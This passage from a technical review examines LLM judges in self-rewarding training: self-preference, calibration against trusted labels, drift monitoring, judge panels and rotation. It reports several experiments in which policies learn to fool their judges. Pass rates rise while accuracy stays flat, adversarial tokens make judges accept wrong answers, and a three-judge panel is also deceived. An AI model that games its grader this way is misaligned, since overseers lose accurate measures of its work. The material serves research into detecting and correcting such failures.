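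When a judge from the other model family did the scoring, Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 experiments, nor in 16 tests with larger judges, including larger models from the policy's own family. These judges still had the preference, and it affected their scores, but they favoured different lists, and their preferences had a correlation of at most 0.12 with those of the policy's own judge. These results don't rule out transfer, because an effect this small could go undetected. Pooled over all the experiments, however, transfer was clearly stronger when the judge was a copy of the policy.

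Because the judge was nearly the same model as the policy, scoring lists by their log-probability effectively rewarded the policy for text to which it already assigned high probability. Training concentrated the policy on its most typical outputs, as the compounding model predicts for a familiarity preference. A judge that reasons through a rubric might transmit much less of this preference, or none, but Kim and Choi didn't test one.

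### Runs in which self-judgment improved

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *StraTA* that a model became better at judging its own work as training went on. They trained Qwen2.5 models to act as agents in text-based simulations of housework, online shopping and science experiments. The model writes a plan, carries it out, and then lists the steps that neither followed the plan nor helped to complete the task. Each listed step loses 0.1 points of reward. The simulation awards up to 1 point for success, so the model's judgment only slightly adjusts an outside reward.

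The researchers compared these judgments with GPT-5.5's on 200 attempts at the start of training and 200 after 50 training steps. Agreement rose from 72.6% to 90.1%. Some of this rise could have come from the later attempts being easier to judge, because a better agent makes fewer bad moves. The published figures imply that GPT-5.5 considered about 62% of the moves bad at the start and 31% later.

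The change in material doesn't explain the improvement, though, because the model's original error rates would have produced only about 71% agreement on the later attempts. The share of bad steps it missed fell from 26% to 11%, and the share of good steps it wrongly listed as bad fell from about 30% to 9%. It therefore became less lenient toward its own mistakes, the opposite of what happened in Zhou's runs. However, these error rates were measured against another model's judgments, and the later mistakes may have been more obvious.

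GPT-5.5 also checked 200 attempts at simulated housework and 200 at simulated shopping for signs that the agent only appeared to follow its plan. It found no confirmed cases, but flagged 1.5% of the housework attempts and 3.0% of the shopping attempts as suspected deception.

#### A judge that trains on mistakes it made on purpose

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) improved a judge of answers about images without human preference data. The model, Llama 3.2 11B, described a picture and then deliberately altered a description, for example by changing tall glass towers to low brick houses. It answered each short-answer question 16 times. The most common answer counted as better, and a different answer picked at random counted as worse.

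The model then judged each pair in both orders. Its reasoning entered the next round's training data only if it reached the expected verdict both times. The share of data that passed this filter rose from 19% to 43% during training.

| Test | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, overall | 38.3% | 45.2% | 52.1% | 48.8% | 53.8% |
| VL-RewardBench, invented details | 30.4% | 36.2% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 51.4% |
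| Multimodal RewardBench, overall | 49.9% | 51.9% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 53.9% |
| Multimodal RewardBench, safety | 31.7% | 28.9% | 30.4% | 30.7% | 32.9% |

The judge's initial accuracy was low, given that random guessing between two answers would be right about half the time. It improved most at spotting details that weren't in the picture, the kind of error it had been trained on. Its accuracy on safety hardly changed, and the training data contained no deliberately harmful answers. A judge trained this way may therefore remain weak at detecting faults that are missing from its training data.

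Lin and colleagues didn't train a policy on the judge's scores. The improved judge might still accept mistakes that a policy would learn to make if trained on those scores.

### Conditions that separate the good runs from the bad

The runs used different models, tasks and measures, so a direct comparison between them says little about causes. Comparisons within a single study are more useful, and several of them point to the amount of outside information in the training signal. Zhou's exact-match control is one. Another comes from Xue and colleagues, who varied the weight of the model's self-judgment while the simulation's own reward stayed the same. The table shows how often a 3-billion-parameter model completed its tasks:

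| Points lost per listed step | Housework | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 64.6% |
| 0.01 | 84.5% | 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 88.6% | 73.4% |
| 1.0 | 87.1% | 61.8% |

In the shopping task, a small self-judgment penalty raised the success rate by almost 9 points, but a penalty as large as the reward for success erased the gain. In the housework task, self-judgment made little difference at any weight. A modest amount of self-judgment can therefore help when the environment already shows whether the task succeeded, but a developer can't infer from these results what to do with essays or advice, where no such signal exists.

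Outside information isn't always better than the model's own. When Lin and colleagues replaced the most common answer with the official one, their judge improved less on the two relevant sets of questions. This was partly because fewer examples passed the filter, but the official answers did worse even with equal amounts of data, perhaps because a judge can pick the right answer for a bad reason. In both versions, though, something other than the judge's verdict determined which answer should win. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also trained a judge on its own judgments, but there the model alone determined which judgment was better, and the scores drifted upwards.

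The model's starting ability also matters. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, two unregulated rounds slightly improved Llama 3 but lowered Llama 2's accuracy by more than 9 points. Llama 2's accuracy rose by 10 points in two rounds with the external judge, so the model was able to learn from better rewards.

Model size and question difficulty predict the gap less reliably. In Zhou's runs without reasoning, even a 14-billion-parameter model had a gap of 53 points. Qwen3 4B, which was allowed to reason, answered 64% of competition mathematics questions correctly and had a gap of only 9 points before training. A strict judge also limits the damage. Llama 3.1 8B initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, and its pass rate and accuracy diverged less during training than Qwen's did.

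Zhou combines the two conditions into a risk score that a developer can calculate before training:

risk = false-positive rate · (1 − accuracy)

For Qwen3 4B without reasoning, this risk score is 0.65 × 0.79, or about 0.51. The score is almost the same as the gap before training, because judges in these experiments rejected few correct answers. It helps identify risky combinations of model and task, but it can't predict how a particular run will turn out. All five Gemma runs started with a score of about 0.41, and their final gaps ranged from 37 to 63 points. Calculating the score requires a sample of answers that someone other than the judge has marked as right or wrong.

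## Tests of statistical adjustment and calibration sets

A developer who can estimate a judge's errors can try to remove them before training on its scores. Most methods estimate the errors from a calibration set, a sample of answers that a trusted source has also scored. In held-out tests, such corrections can make average scores much more accurate. But DPO and GRPO learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and many corrections leave those comparisons unchanged.

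### Subtracting a known bias

The regression that Spiliopoulou and colleagues used to estimate self-preference also works in reverse. In the earlier example, the judge has a slope of 0.8 and a self term of 0.25, and it gives one of its own answers 0.65. Subtracting the self term and dividing by the slope recovers the human score:

(0.65 − 0.25) / 0.8 = 0.5

An unrelated model's answer has no self term, so a score of 0.48 corrects to 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6. The judge ranked its own answer first, but the correction puts the unrelated model's answer first.

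In a basic self-rewarding round, the policy's answers are compared only with each other, so the self-preference term cancels. Subtracting it matters only when the policy's answers are compared with answers from another source or must pass a fixed cutoff.

### Calibration with trusted essays

Sunkavalli tested the same kind of subtraction for severity. For each judge in the essay audit, human scores for a small set of Portuguese essays provided an estimate of its average severity. Sunkavalli subtracted this estimate from the judge's scores for 400 other essays and repeated the test with 200 random splits of the data. The errors below are averages over the judges, in points out of 1,000:

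| Correction | Trusted essays | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the average difference | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the average difference | 100 | 160 |
| Linear fit | 100 | 154 |
| Match percentiles | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays provided most of the benefit. The linear fit also adjusts the spread of the scores, but its advantage over simple subtraction was within the margin of error. These tests were exploratory additions to the pre-registered study.

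More essays would probably not reduce the error much further. The audit's figures imply that the human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would have produced an error of about 180, less than the uncorrected judges' 191. The judges' scores correlated with the human scores at about .52 on average. At that correlation, the smallest error any linear correction can achieve is

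180 × √(1 − 0.52²) ≈ 154

The linear fit had already reached this limit. The remaining error comes from disagreement about individual essays, and some of that disagreement may be due to mistakes in the human scores.

Percentile matching gives an essay at the judge's 30th percentile the score at the human 30th percentile. Sunkavalli attributes the method's larger error of 178 points to overfitting, but overfitting need not explain much of it. Two sets of scores with the same average, the same spread and a correlation of .52 would differ by about 180 × √(2 × 0.48) ≈ 176 points anyway. Percentile matching makes the overall distribution of scores resemble the human one, which is a different goal from predicting each score accurately. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) pursues the first goal by mapping a frozen judge's scores onto the distribution of human ratings.

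Calibration can also change which judge is the best choice. Before correction, the typical error was 183 points for Llama 3.3 and 243 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of Sonnet's error came from scoring more harshly than the humans did. Correcting for each judge's average difference from the human scores would leave errors of about 181 for Llama and 153 for Sonnet.

#### What calibration does at a pass mark

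Calibration can reduce a judge's average error and still leave many wrong decisions. With a pass mark of 600 points, Nova Lite, a severe judge, wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After calibration with 100 trusted essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, a total of 26% misclassified. A self-rewarding method that keeps every answer above a fixed score would have the same problem and would train on the wrongly passed answers.

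A calibration also depends on the grading instructions. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), changing the scoring protocol moved four judges' average scores by 22 to 46 points out of 100. The size of the change varied by judge, so a single adjustment couldn't have corrected all four.

### Correcting a pass rate

When a judge only accepts or rejects answers, its pass rate depends on the policy's accuracy and on the judge's error rates:

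pass rate = false-positive rate + accuracy × judge discrimination

Solving for accuracy gives the correction:

accuracy = (pass rate − false-positive rate) / judge discrimination

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the pass rate and the error rates.

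Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its discrimination is the difference, 0.6, so a pass rate of 48% gives a corrected accuracy of (0.48 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 30%. Without correction, this judge's pass rate overstates a policy's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%.

Lee and colleagues simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of accuracy. Each simulation used 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few levels of accuracy.

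The researchers also tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers as the voters, and they used 10% of the votes for calibration and the rest for testing. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. The intervals were still wide, at 18 to 27 percentage points.

With the same number of human labels, a developer could instead measure accuracy directly and ignore the judge. For a judge that is equally good at recognizing correct and wrong answers, the mathematics of Lee and colleagues implies that the correction is more precise than direct measurement only if the judge's discrimination exceeds about 0.71 and the policy has middling accuracy. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough to beat direct labelling. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval,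 where the better answer was easier to identify.

### Error rates that expire during training

The formula assumes that the judge treats correct and wrong answers the same way in the calibration set and in the new data. Zhou's self-play experiment shows what can happen when training breaks this assumption. The table applies the formula to Qwen3 4B's results on the mathematics problems:

| Stage and error rates used | Pass rate | False-positive rate | Discrimination | Corrected accuracy | True accuracy |
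|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, original rates | 71.6% | 65.1% | 0.313 | 21% | 20.9% |
| After training, original rates | 93.8% | 65.1% | 0.313 | 92% | 20.2% |
| After training, new rates from one run | 93.8% | 90.6% | 0.059 | 54% | 20.2% |

The first estimate is necessarily right because the error rates came from the same answers as the pass rate. In the second row, the developer still uses those rates after training. After correction, almost the whole rise in the pass rate therefore appears to come from better answers, when it actually came from the judge accepting more wrong ones.

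Recalibrating helps much less than it should. The third row combines a pass rate averaged over three runs with error rates from only one of them. That run's pass rate must have been about 91.8%, which would have given the right answer of about 20%. This two-point mismatch therefore moved the estimate by 34 points. The correction divides by the discrimination, so any error in the pass rate is multiplied by 17 at a discrimination of 0.059, compared with about 3 at the original 0.313.

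Sampling error grows in the same way. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in the calibration set, the standard error of the corrected accuracy would be about 12 percentage points before training and 40 after. Restoring the original precision would take about 11 times as many calibration answers. If the developer instead checked 200 randomly chosen answers and ignored the judge, the standard error would be about 3 points.

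Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays valid if the share of correct answers changes but the judge's error rates don't. Simpler methods, such as subtracting the average gap between the judge and the trusted labels, become biased in that case. In Zhou's experiment, by contrast, the share of correct answers hardly moved, but the false-positive rate rose by 25 points. Subtracting the original gap of 50.7 points from the final pass rate would have given an accuracy of 43%. That is more than twice the true accuracy, but much closer to it than the 92% from the error-rate formula.

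Lee and colleagues also describe a version that estimates error rates separately for different groups of answers, such as short and long ones. This version would help correct the scores if a policy started writing more of the long answers that a judge tends to accept too readily, but it couldn't account for a new kind of mistake within a group.

### Correcting the order of two answers

Even a perfect estimate of accuracy doesn't identify which answers are correct. In the run with the new error rates, an answer that the judge accepted after training had about a 21% chance of being correct, compared with 9% for one it rejected. The correction provides these probabilities, but it assigns the same one to every accepted answer, so DPO would still train on the same pairs of accepted and rejected answers.

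The same limit applies to numerical scores. Subtraction, a linear fit with a positive slope and percentile matching can create ties, but they can't reverse a judge's ranking. Subtraction and linear fits also leave the GRPO advantages unchanged. Percentile matching can change them, because it may stretch some gaps between scores more than others.

A correction can reduce a judge's average error by removing its ability to rank answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to human ones. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring software could not read the resulting output, so it gave everything a default rating of 3 out of 5. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken instructions as the best version. Such ratings provide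 no DPO pairs because every answer has the same score.

To improve the order, a correction needs information beyond the score, such as who graded the answer, who wrote it or what it contains.

#### Rasch correction of human labels

Knowing who graded each answer helps when different raters grade different answers. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the many-facet Rasch model to 6,312 human ratings from an early study of RLHF. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles on four criteria, using a 1-to-7 scale. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them language models.

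T5, which had learned from example summaries, had the highest average rating of any model. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. Severe raters had scored one of these two models, so its raw average was too low. The correction also accounted for raters who avoided the ends of the scale.

The new ranking may be no more accurate than the old one, because the study had no outside standard to compare them with. The raters also agreed only moderately, with values from .31 to .50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers had to fit a separate model for each source because they could not estimate a single model for all of them. Separate models don't automatically share a zero point, so comparisons between sources are less secure. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept.

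This correction would change nothing in a basic self-rewarding round, which has only one judge. It could help a developer who sends different answers to different judges, as long as the judges grade some of the same answers.

#### Changing the judge's internal scores

Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, trained a small correction that adjusts a frozen judge's internal activity for each answer. It learns from individual people's ratings, so it can predict the distribution of their opinions as well as the average. Across 14 benchmarks and four judges, the average rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.449 to 0.579.

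Rank correlation depends only on order, so this gain is more relevant to training than a smaller average error would be, but most of the disagreement with people remained. The correction is also learned from existing answers, so it might not work on answers from a policy trained on the corrected scores.

### Moving judges towards a consensus

UDA, short for Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, corrects judges without trusted labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, had ten models compare one another's answers to 500 prompts. Each judge's verdicts produced a separate set of Elo ratings, the system used in chess:

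new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The constant K sets how far one comparison can move a rating. UDA replaces K and the raw result with values from a small neural network. The network receives a numerical summary of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt, so it can learn to give less weight to a win by an answer that resembles the judge's. It is trained to move each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges' ratings.

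The researchers then applied the network to 100 new prompts for which they had human ratings:

| Method | Spread between judges | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 194 | 0.651 |
| UDA | 71 | 0.812 |
| UDA without the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.510 |
| Average of the original ratings | none | 0.89 |

UDA brought the typical judge much closer to the human ratings. But averaging the ten judges' original ratings did even better, so with all ten judges available, the neural network was unnecessary for ranking these models. The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only ten models.

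The third row shows that agreement between judges is a poor measure of accuracy. Without the judges' own answers, the network made the judges agree slightly more with one another and much less with people.

Moving judges towards their average can't remove a bias they share. Zhang and colleagues describe the adjustment with a simplified equation:

new error = α × judge's error + (1 − α) × average error

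Here α is between 0 and 1, and a smaller value moves the judges' scores closer together. Suppose three judges overrate long answers by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 points. With α at 0.5, their errors become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The judges now agree more, but the average error is still 0.3, and the most accurate judge's error has doubled. If the errors had been −0.3, 0 and +0.3, the same adjustment would have halved the two nonzero errors.

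The researchers prove that the total size of the errors can't increase under this equation, but in the example with long answers it doesn't decrease either. They acknowledge that UDA may reinforce a bias that most judges share. The method also needs several judges from the start, but a self-rewarding loop has only one.

### Monitoring a judge for drift

A calibration is useful only until the judge changes. The simplest way to check for a change is to have the old and new versions score the same essays. With 20 essays, Sunkavalli could detect four of the five version changes in the audit at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, required about 100 essays.

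Calibrating each version against trusted scores on 100 essays reduced the false 133-point decline between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to about zero on average. Individual errors were usually within 13 points.

If a developer repeats an ordinary significance test after every new score, chance will eventually produce a result that looks significant. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that this practice raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

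Li's alternative has the current judge regularly score items from a fixed set with human labels, and treats the results as a series of bets that the gap between the judge and those labels has changed. If the gap has not changed, the bets neither gain nor lose on average, and the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. The developer can therefore check after every score while still controlling the false-alarm rate.

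The fixed set also helps to identify whether the judge or the product changed. A worse product can't affect the judge's scores on old items, so a change in those scores points to the judge. Li's monitor detected a switch of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product. When Li instead gave the judge stricter instructions, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

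In a self-rewarding loop, this monitor would detect a change in the judge's standard, but it would miss part of what went wrong in Zhou's experiment. Even a frozen copy of the original judge accepted more of the policy's later mistakes. Its scores on a fixed set of old answers would have stayed the same, since neither the judge nor the answers had changed. Li's monitor for product quality would also have missed the problem, because it detects falling scores and the scores for the policy's new answers rose. To detect this failure, a developer has to keep checking new answers from the current policy against a trusted source.

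#### Trusted labels can also go out of date

People's standards change as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 blind votes on Chatbot Arena between pairs of models that had not changed. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of votes that called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among the same voters over time.

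In 2024, when the data were densest, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Old human comparisons may therefore still be useful for ranking answers after old judgments of what is acceptable are out of date. Using votes on other unchanged models as a reference removed most of the drift, cutting the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. A developer who collects calibration labels over a long period could similarly have people regrade some old answers along with the new ones.

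### Tuning a judge on its calibration set

A developer can rewrite the judge's instructions until it agrees with the trusted labels, instead of correcting its scores. Agreement on those same labels then overstates the judge's accuracy. Wahi tuned a code-quality judge on 15 software directories, where it gave the exact reference score in 80% of cases. With the same instructions, it did so in only 51.9% of cases on the full set of 54 directories.

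The full set appears to include the 15 directories used for tuning. If so, the judge matched 12 of those 15 but only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of that drop may come from the labels, because senior engineers scored the 15, while a model calibrated to their scores labelled the rest.

Exact agreement on the full set changed little, from 46.3% to 42.6%, over four rounds of rewording the rubric with stricter definitions, rules for known defects and verification steps. Asking the judge to write its reasons before the score then raised agreement to 51.9%, a gain of five directories. A developer who tunes instructions this way needs a second set of trusted labels that is not used in the tuning.

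### Corrections inside a training loop

A brief search found no experiment that used a many-facet Rasch model or another statistical model of raters to correct scores in a self-rewarding loop. The closest evidence is Gupta and Joshi's review of training with imperfect checkers, which covers tasks with correct answers.

Backward correction uses both of a checker's error rates to adjust the training update, and becomes noisy as discrimination shrinks. It may do little in GRPO, as applying the pass-rate formula to single verdicts shows. With Zhou's original error rates, every acceptance becomes a reward of (1 − 0.651) / 0.313 = 1.12, and every rejection becomes (0 − 0.651) / 0.313 = −2.08. These rewards are right on average, but GRPO rescales them within each group, which produces exactly the same advantages as the uncorrected verdicts.

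Forward correction needs only the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. A developer can estimate this share during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second model. In a test where the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, correcting with this estimate raised the final result from 20.4 to 31.2. But the correction failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own errors, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates. This failure is more relevant to self-rewarding training, where the judge is likely to share the policy's misconceptions. Gupta and Joshi add that neither correction has been tested where the policy can learn to exploit a checker's false positives.

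Retraining the judge on examples that fool it has worked better against such exploits. In one experiment in the review, researchers searched for tokens that made a judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to resist them. Across ten runs of GRPO, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judges. A new search still found tokens that made the retrained judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers.

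## Tests of judge panels, judge rotation and answering before grading

Averaging the scores of several judges removes errors that the judges make separately, but not errors they share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much remains. If all the judges' errors have the same variance and an average correlation of c, the mean score of k judges keeps this share of one judge's error variance:

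share = c + (1 − c)/k

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging the scores of a panel of five leaves 0.3 + 0.7/5 = 0.44 of a single judge's error variance. Ten judges leave 0.37, and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.3. The formula covers only errors that differ between answers to the same prompt, because errors that shift every answer's score equally cancel when training compares the answers.

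Generating more answers can cancel the benefit of a panel. When a method picks the highest-scoring of K answers, Afrin and Shihab prove that the panel overrates the winner by at most √(2v · log K) on average, where v reflects the variance of the panel's error. This bound is about the same for five judges with a correlation of 0.3 choosing among 23 answers as for one judge choosing among four.

Scores from a panel can't reveal an error that all its judges share, as in the earlier example of three judges that favored long answers. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. They also show that random mistakes in the outside standard used to find such errors look like a shared error, which makes the panel appear worse than it is.

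A panel reduces self-preference more reliably than it removes errors the judges share. If one of k judges is the policy and the others are unrelated to it, the mean score contains only 1/k of the policy's self-preference. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, used three judges from three companies. Each judge gave models from its own company an extra 0.025 to 0.034 points on a 1-to-5 scale, which raised those models' mean panel score by about 0.01 points.

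Dilution should also make a familiarity preference compound more slowly. In the earlier model, a familiar but worse answer gained ground if its log-odds started above 0.5. If only one judge in five has the preference, λ falls from 0.2 to 0.04 and the threshold rises to 0.1/0.04 = 2.5, so the familiar answer would have to start with a probability above about 92% to gain ground. The benefit is smaller if the other judges find the same text familiar, which is likely when they have learned from similar data.

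### How many independent judges a panel contains

Interest in panels grew after 2024, when Verga and colleagues found that a jury of smaller, varied models outperformed a single large judge on six data sets. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such a jury contains. The reciprocal of the share above gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

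effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) · c)

Nine models from seven families classified pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel with an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

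The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar data sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. According to Kohli, this doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Verga and colleagues compared their jury with the average judge. A developer also needs trusted labels to find out which judge is best. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

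Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. Judges' errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's worth from 2.18 to 1.93. Anand found a larger advantage in mixing families, but measured disagreement between judges rather than shared mistakes.

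Some of the correlation may come from items on which people disagree. On the 179 items with the clearest human majority, the panel was worth 2.67 judges, better but still far from nine. Kohli also tested the panel on choosing the better of two answers, the task closest to preference training, where it was worth 1.99 judges.

### Panels and self-preference

Pombal and colleagues tested a panel directly against self-preference. The largest judge from each of five families voted on whether an answer met a requirement, and the majority decided. The researchers then calculated the panel's overestimation ratio for each member's answers:

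| Panel member | Code, judging alone | Code, panel | Instructions, judging alone | Instructions, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

On code, the ratio fell significantly for four of the five members. On instruction following, none of the changes was significant.

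A lower ratio isn't always fairer, since a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. Gemma judged its own code almost exactly as it judged other models', with a ratio of 1.03, but the panel passed Gemma's failures less than half as often as those of unrelated models. Llama's ratio also moved further from 1 with the panel. Only GPT-5 and Claude clearly moved towards equal treatment. Gemma's and Llama's mistakes may have been easier for the panel to spot, and GPT-5's harder, which would also explain part of GPT-5's remaining ratio of 4.18.

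Shared errors probably explain another part. When Pombal and colleagues looked only at requirements that all twelve models had failed, the five judges still agreed more than expected by chance. The correct verdict in all these cases is "fail", so the agreement must come from judges wrongly passing the same outputs.

The researchers conclude that the quality of the judges matters more for reducing self-preference than the number of model families. Their regression doesn't establish this. It covers all 2,497 possible panels of two to six judges, but it predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of the panel's combined verdict. Its coefficient for judge accuracy is also positive, so more accurate judges are associated with more self-preference. GPT-5, which is the most accurate judge on code and has a ratio of 20, may account for much of that association.

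#### Group polling

*Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Genii, a method that uses a group of models to train judges rather than to combine their verdicts. Each model answers a question five times, and a text encoder measures how similar each answer is to the other models' answers to the same question. The answers with the highest and lowest average similarity become the preferred and rejected answers in a DPO pair, which is used to train every model in the group. No model scores its own work, but if most of the group made the same mistake, the training would favor it.

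To test for bias, the researchers measured how often a judge preferred its own wrong answer to another model's correct one. The table includes a control in which they picked the DPO pairs at random:

| Judge | Training | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 63.5% | 62.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | random pairs | 53.8% | 50.9% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Genii | 52.1% | 50.4% | 49.2% |
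| Gemma 2 9B | none | 32.4% | 40.6% | 46.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | random pairs | 40.3% | 44.9% | 51.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Genii | 28.9% | 34.4% | 40.7% |

For Qwen, random pairs produced most of the improvement, so the group's opinion can't be the main cause. For Gemma, random pairs made the bias worse, while Genii reduced it. In a group of only Qwen models, the 14-billion-parameter judge improved on two question sets but got worse on TriviaQA, from 21.4% to 31.1%.

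The test also uses answers that the models wrote before training. By the second measurement, training has changed the judge, and it assigns a lower probability to those old mistakes. The results therefore don't show how it would grade the mistakes it makes now, which are the ones that matter in a self-rewarding loop.

### Rotating the judge

Rotation uses one judge at a time and costs no more than a single judge. Its effect depends on when the judge changes. The table assumes that the policy is one of the judges and grades its own answers when its turn comes:

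| The judge changes with each | Effect on severity | Effect on self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| Training round | cancels in DPO and GRPO, but a fixed cutoff becomes easier or harder from round to round | a uniform bonus cancels; the policy's preferences among its own answers apply fully in its own rounds |
| Prompt | cancels in DPO and GRPO, but a fixed cutoff admits more answers on prompts with a lenient judge | a uniform bonus cancels; the preferences apply fully on its share of the prompts |
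| Answer | doesn't cancel, and can reverse the order of two answers | even a uniform bonus changes the order, because only some answers receive it |

Rotating judges from one answer to the next is the worst choice. Only the answers the policy grades then receive its self-preference bonus, so a bonus that would do no harm if the policy graded every answer can rank a weaker answer first. A difference in severity between judges can do the same.

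The theory predicts that rotating judges by prompt will push the policy in roughly the same direction as a panel's average score, as long as each update is small. Under the covariance rule, the effects of separate prompts add up, which partly cancels preferences that differ between judges but not those they share. It also predicts that rotating judges by round will give the policy longer to learn each judge's weaknesses, and that the final judge will have the last influence on the policy.

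A search of recent papers found no experiment that compared rotation schedules with each other or with a fixed judge. The nearest example is *AgentTune* (2026), a software toolkit for training models that use tools. It keeps the same judge but can randomly choose the wording of the judge's instructions for every call, so that a policy can't adapt to one wording. The paper's description of this feature includes no test of it. If each answer were graded in a separate call, this would amount to rotation by answer, and differences in severity between wordings would affect how the answers compare. The toolkit can also score all the answers in one call, which avoids the problem.

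### Training with one outside judge

Several studies have used a single other model as the judge instead of the policy. Their results are evidence about the choice of judge, but not about judge rotation or panels.

*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) used rubric scores to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on open-ended tasks. The model's result rose from 7.22 to 13.64 when it judged itself, to 14.56 with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge and to 17.89 with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Self-judging thus produced about 60% of the gain achieved with the largest judge. A 20-billion-parameter judge from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family reached 17.20 in fewer training steps, but the final grader was also a GPT-OSS model, so family preference could have raised that result.

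*QUBRIC* (2026) trained the same policy with a 32-billion-parameter judge, a 235-billion-parameter judge and a leading commercial model, and all three produced policies of similar quality. The paper's explanation is that applying a given rubric consistently matters more than the judge's general ability. None of the three runs used the policy as its own judge, so the comparison doesn't test self-preference.

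An outside judge still has preferences that a policy can learn. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), a Qwen judge rewarded policies for solving mathematics problems in varied ways, but the reward did not make the solutions more varied. The Qwen judge gave these policies higher ratings for variety than did a GPT judge that was not used in training. For policies that had never trained on the Qwen judge's scores, the GPT judge gave the higher ratings.

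Zhou tried an outside judge in the self-play experiment where Qwen3 4B's pass rate rose while its accuracy stayed flat. With a Llama model as the judge, the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was 40 percentage points, compared with 61 when Qwen judged itself on the same 128 questions. Llama was the stricter judge to begin with, so the smaller gap may be due more to its strictness than to its coming from a different model family.

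### Panels as the training reward

Zhou then assembled a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma that accepted an answer only if all three judges did. It first graded answers from a policy trained on its own verdicts. The panel accepted 44% of that policy's wrong answers early in training and 65% later, averaged over three runs. In one run, all three judges newly accepted 255 wrong answers. For 117 of these, no judge had accepted the policy's earlier attempt at the same question.

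Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73% and lowered the panel's discrimination from 0.36 to 0.06. Accuracy didn't change. A larger Qwen judge that wasn't used in training accepted 56% of the wrong answers before training and 85% after, so the policy had learned something that also fooled a judge it hadn't trained against. But that judge came from the same model family as the policy, which makes this a weaker test than one with an unrelated judge.

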